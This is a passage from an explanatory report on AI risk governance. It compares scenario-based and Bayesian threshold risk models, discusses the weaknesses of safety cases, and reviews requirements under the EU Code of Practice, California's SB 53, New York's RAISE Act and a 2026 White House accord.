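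Touzet and colleagues describe a possible arrangement in which AI developers estimate the likelihood and size of harm and regulators compare the estimates with limits set in advance. They leave the limits to policymakers. Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, and companies must show that they meet the standard. AI companies have mostly governed themselves. Behrens and Özcan add that several industries got their thresholds only after a disaster. For example, the United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, after several had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976.

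### Two proposals for AI risk models

Jackson and colleagues compare two ways of producing the estimates. One is SaferAI's scenario-based method. The other comes from *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, which proposes Bayesian networks for working out whether a threat has crossed a threshold. SaferAI uses Bayesian networks too, so the proposals differ mainly in the question they are meant to answer:

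| | Scenario-based estimation | Threshold network |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | a particular attacker, target and method | the threshold and the factors that determine whether a threat crosses it |
| Structure | the steps of one attack | the wider system, including defences |
| Main result | a range for yearly damage | the probability that the threat crosses the threshold |
| Typical use | finding the step where a safeguard would help most | triggering a response, such as a pause or an audit |
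| Main weakness | omits attacks that nobody selected | needs many probabilities that experts can hardly estimate |

SaferAI's nine scenarios leave out others, so their total can show that a risk exceeds a limit but not that it is below that limit. A threshold network has the same problem, because its builders can also leave out causes of harm.

Feedback is hard to model with either method. A successful wave of attacks leads firms to improve their defences, which reduces later attacks, but the arrows in a Bayesian network must not form a loop. An analyst can avoid the loop by giving each month its own set of nodes, so that attacks in March affect defences in April. A network of 20 nodes then grows to 240 for one year, and experts have to estimate how each month affects the next. Jackson and colleagues mention the simpler alternative of keeping the model static and updating it often.

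The scenario-based method is more developed. SaferAI has nine quantified models, whereas *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* leaves open whether researchers should build a network for each class of threshold or one large network for many. According to the paper, they will probably start with small or medium-sized networks that answer narrow questions. Both methods will be harder to apply outside cybersecurity. Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent of the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue exists for biological and chemical weapons, manipulation or loss of control, so each team has to invent its own list of steps.

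The workshop was moving towards agreement that the field needs several models instead of one, and that seems right. A firm protecting itself from ransomware needs to know which step to block, and an error that affects all the options equally will not change its choice. The same error could reverse a regulator's decision about whether to allow a release, because that decision depends on whether the system is above or below a limit.

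### Safety cases

In a safety case, a company sets out its reasons for believing that people can use a system safely for one purpose and in one setting. The author divides a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The author also looks for defeaters, which are conditions under which the argument would fail. The retailer's safety case might look like this:

- **Main claim:** the agent is very unlikely to lose more than $100,000 between checks.
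  - Money can leave only through the refund account. *Evidence:* an inspection of every payment route.
  - The account never holds more than $100,000. *Evidence:* a proof about the payment software.
  - Thieves are unlikely to get the password that controls the limit. *Evidence:* an estimated chance of 0.2% a year.
- **Possible defeater:** the agent can also issue store credit.

A safety case can combine the deterministic evidence for the account's limit with the probabilistic evidence about thieves because it only requires an explanation of why each result supports the claim above it. British nuclear operators submit safety cases to their regulator and must update them when a plant changes significantly, according to Behrens and Özcan.

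An argument with many parts needs strong support for each one. If a safety case depends on ten independent claims and its author is 95% confident in each, the chance that all ten are true is only 60%, which is too low for the case to succeed. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, the author would need about 99.5% confidence in every claim. Touzet and colleagues observe that uncertainty also compounds across the inputs to a risk model, but that the model can remain useful because a wide range of possible harm is still informative.

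People who write safety cases also tend to replace an untestable claim with a testable one. "This model could not help a novice make a weapon" might become "this model scored below 40% on a laboratory test", and readers may forget that the two claims differ. Leveson, whose criticism Touzet and colleagues cite, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will concentrate on favourable evidence. She recommends trying to show that it is unsafe.

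For these reasons, Touzet and colleagues do not accept a safety case as a substitute for a risk model. Someone writing a safety case looks for the least evidence that would make the argument credible, while a risk modeller tries to find every way harm could occur. Someone who lists every way money can leave the retailer is more likely to notice the store credit than someone defending the refund account.

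### What the rules require

According to Jackson and colleagues, companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to estimate and model the systemic risks of their most advanced models with "state of the art" methods. The Code does not define these methods, and specialists have not agreed on them, so one company could submit a Monte Carlo simulation and another a table of broad risk bands, and both could argue that they had complied.

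California's SB 53 requires developers to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to publish their assessments and safeguards. Its figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion define how severe a catastrophic event must be, but the law sets no numerical limit on the probability. If one developer estimated the yearly chance of such an event at 0.1% and another at 5%, the law would not determine whether either was too high. It also lets developers choose how to calculate the probability.

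This freedom is deliberate, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Lawmakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The approach is reasonable while the methods are immature, but it will produce less evidence if the disclosures are not comparable, as when one company estimates yearly damage and another reports a capability level. California could require companies to state the unit of harm for every estimate, the period and scenarios it covers, and the baseline without AI, without prescribing a method.

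From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will similarly require large developers to establish and disclose safety frameworks that address severe harms, such as automated crime and AI-assisted biological weapons. Developers can again choose their own risk model.

The US standards due in the same month are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord that creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It calls for controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies are to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for their technical controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). No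 date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

These commitments concern controls, not estimates of likelihood or harm. They are closer to deterministic analysis than to probabilistic modelling, but each company sets its own standards. If a company's standard requires its monitors to raise an alert within 30 minutes, an auditor can check whether they do. Whether 30 minutes is soon enough depends on how much harm the model could do in that time, and the accord does not require anyone to estimate that.
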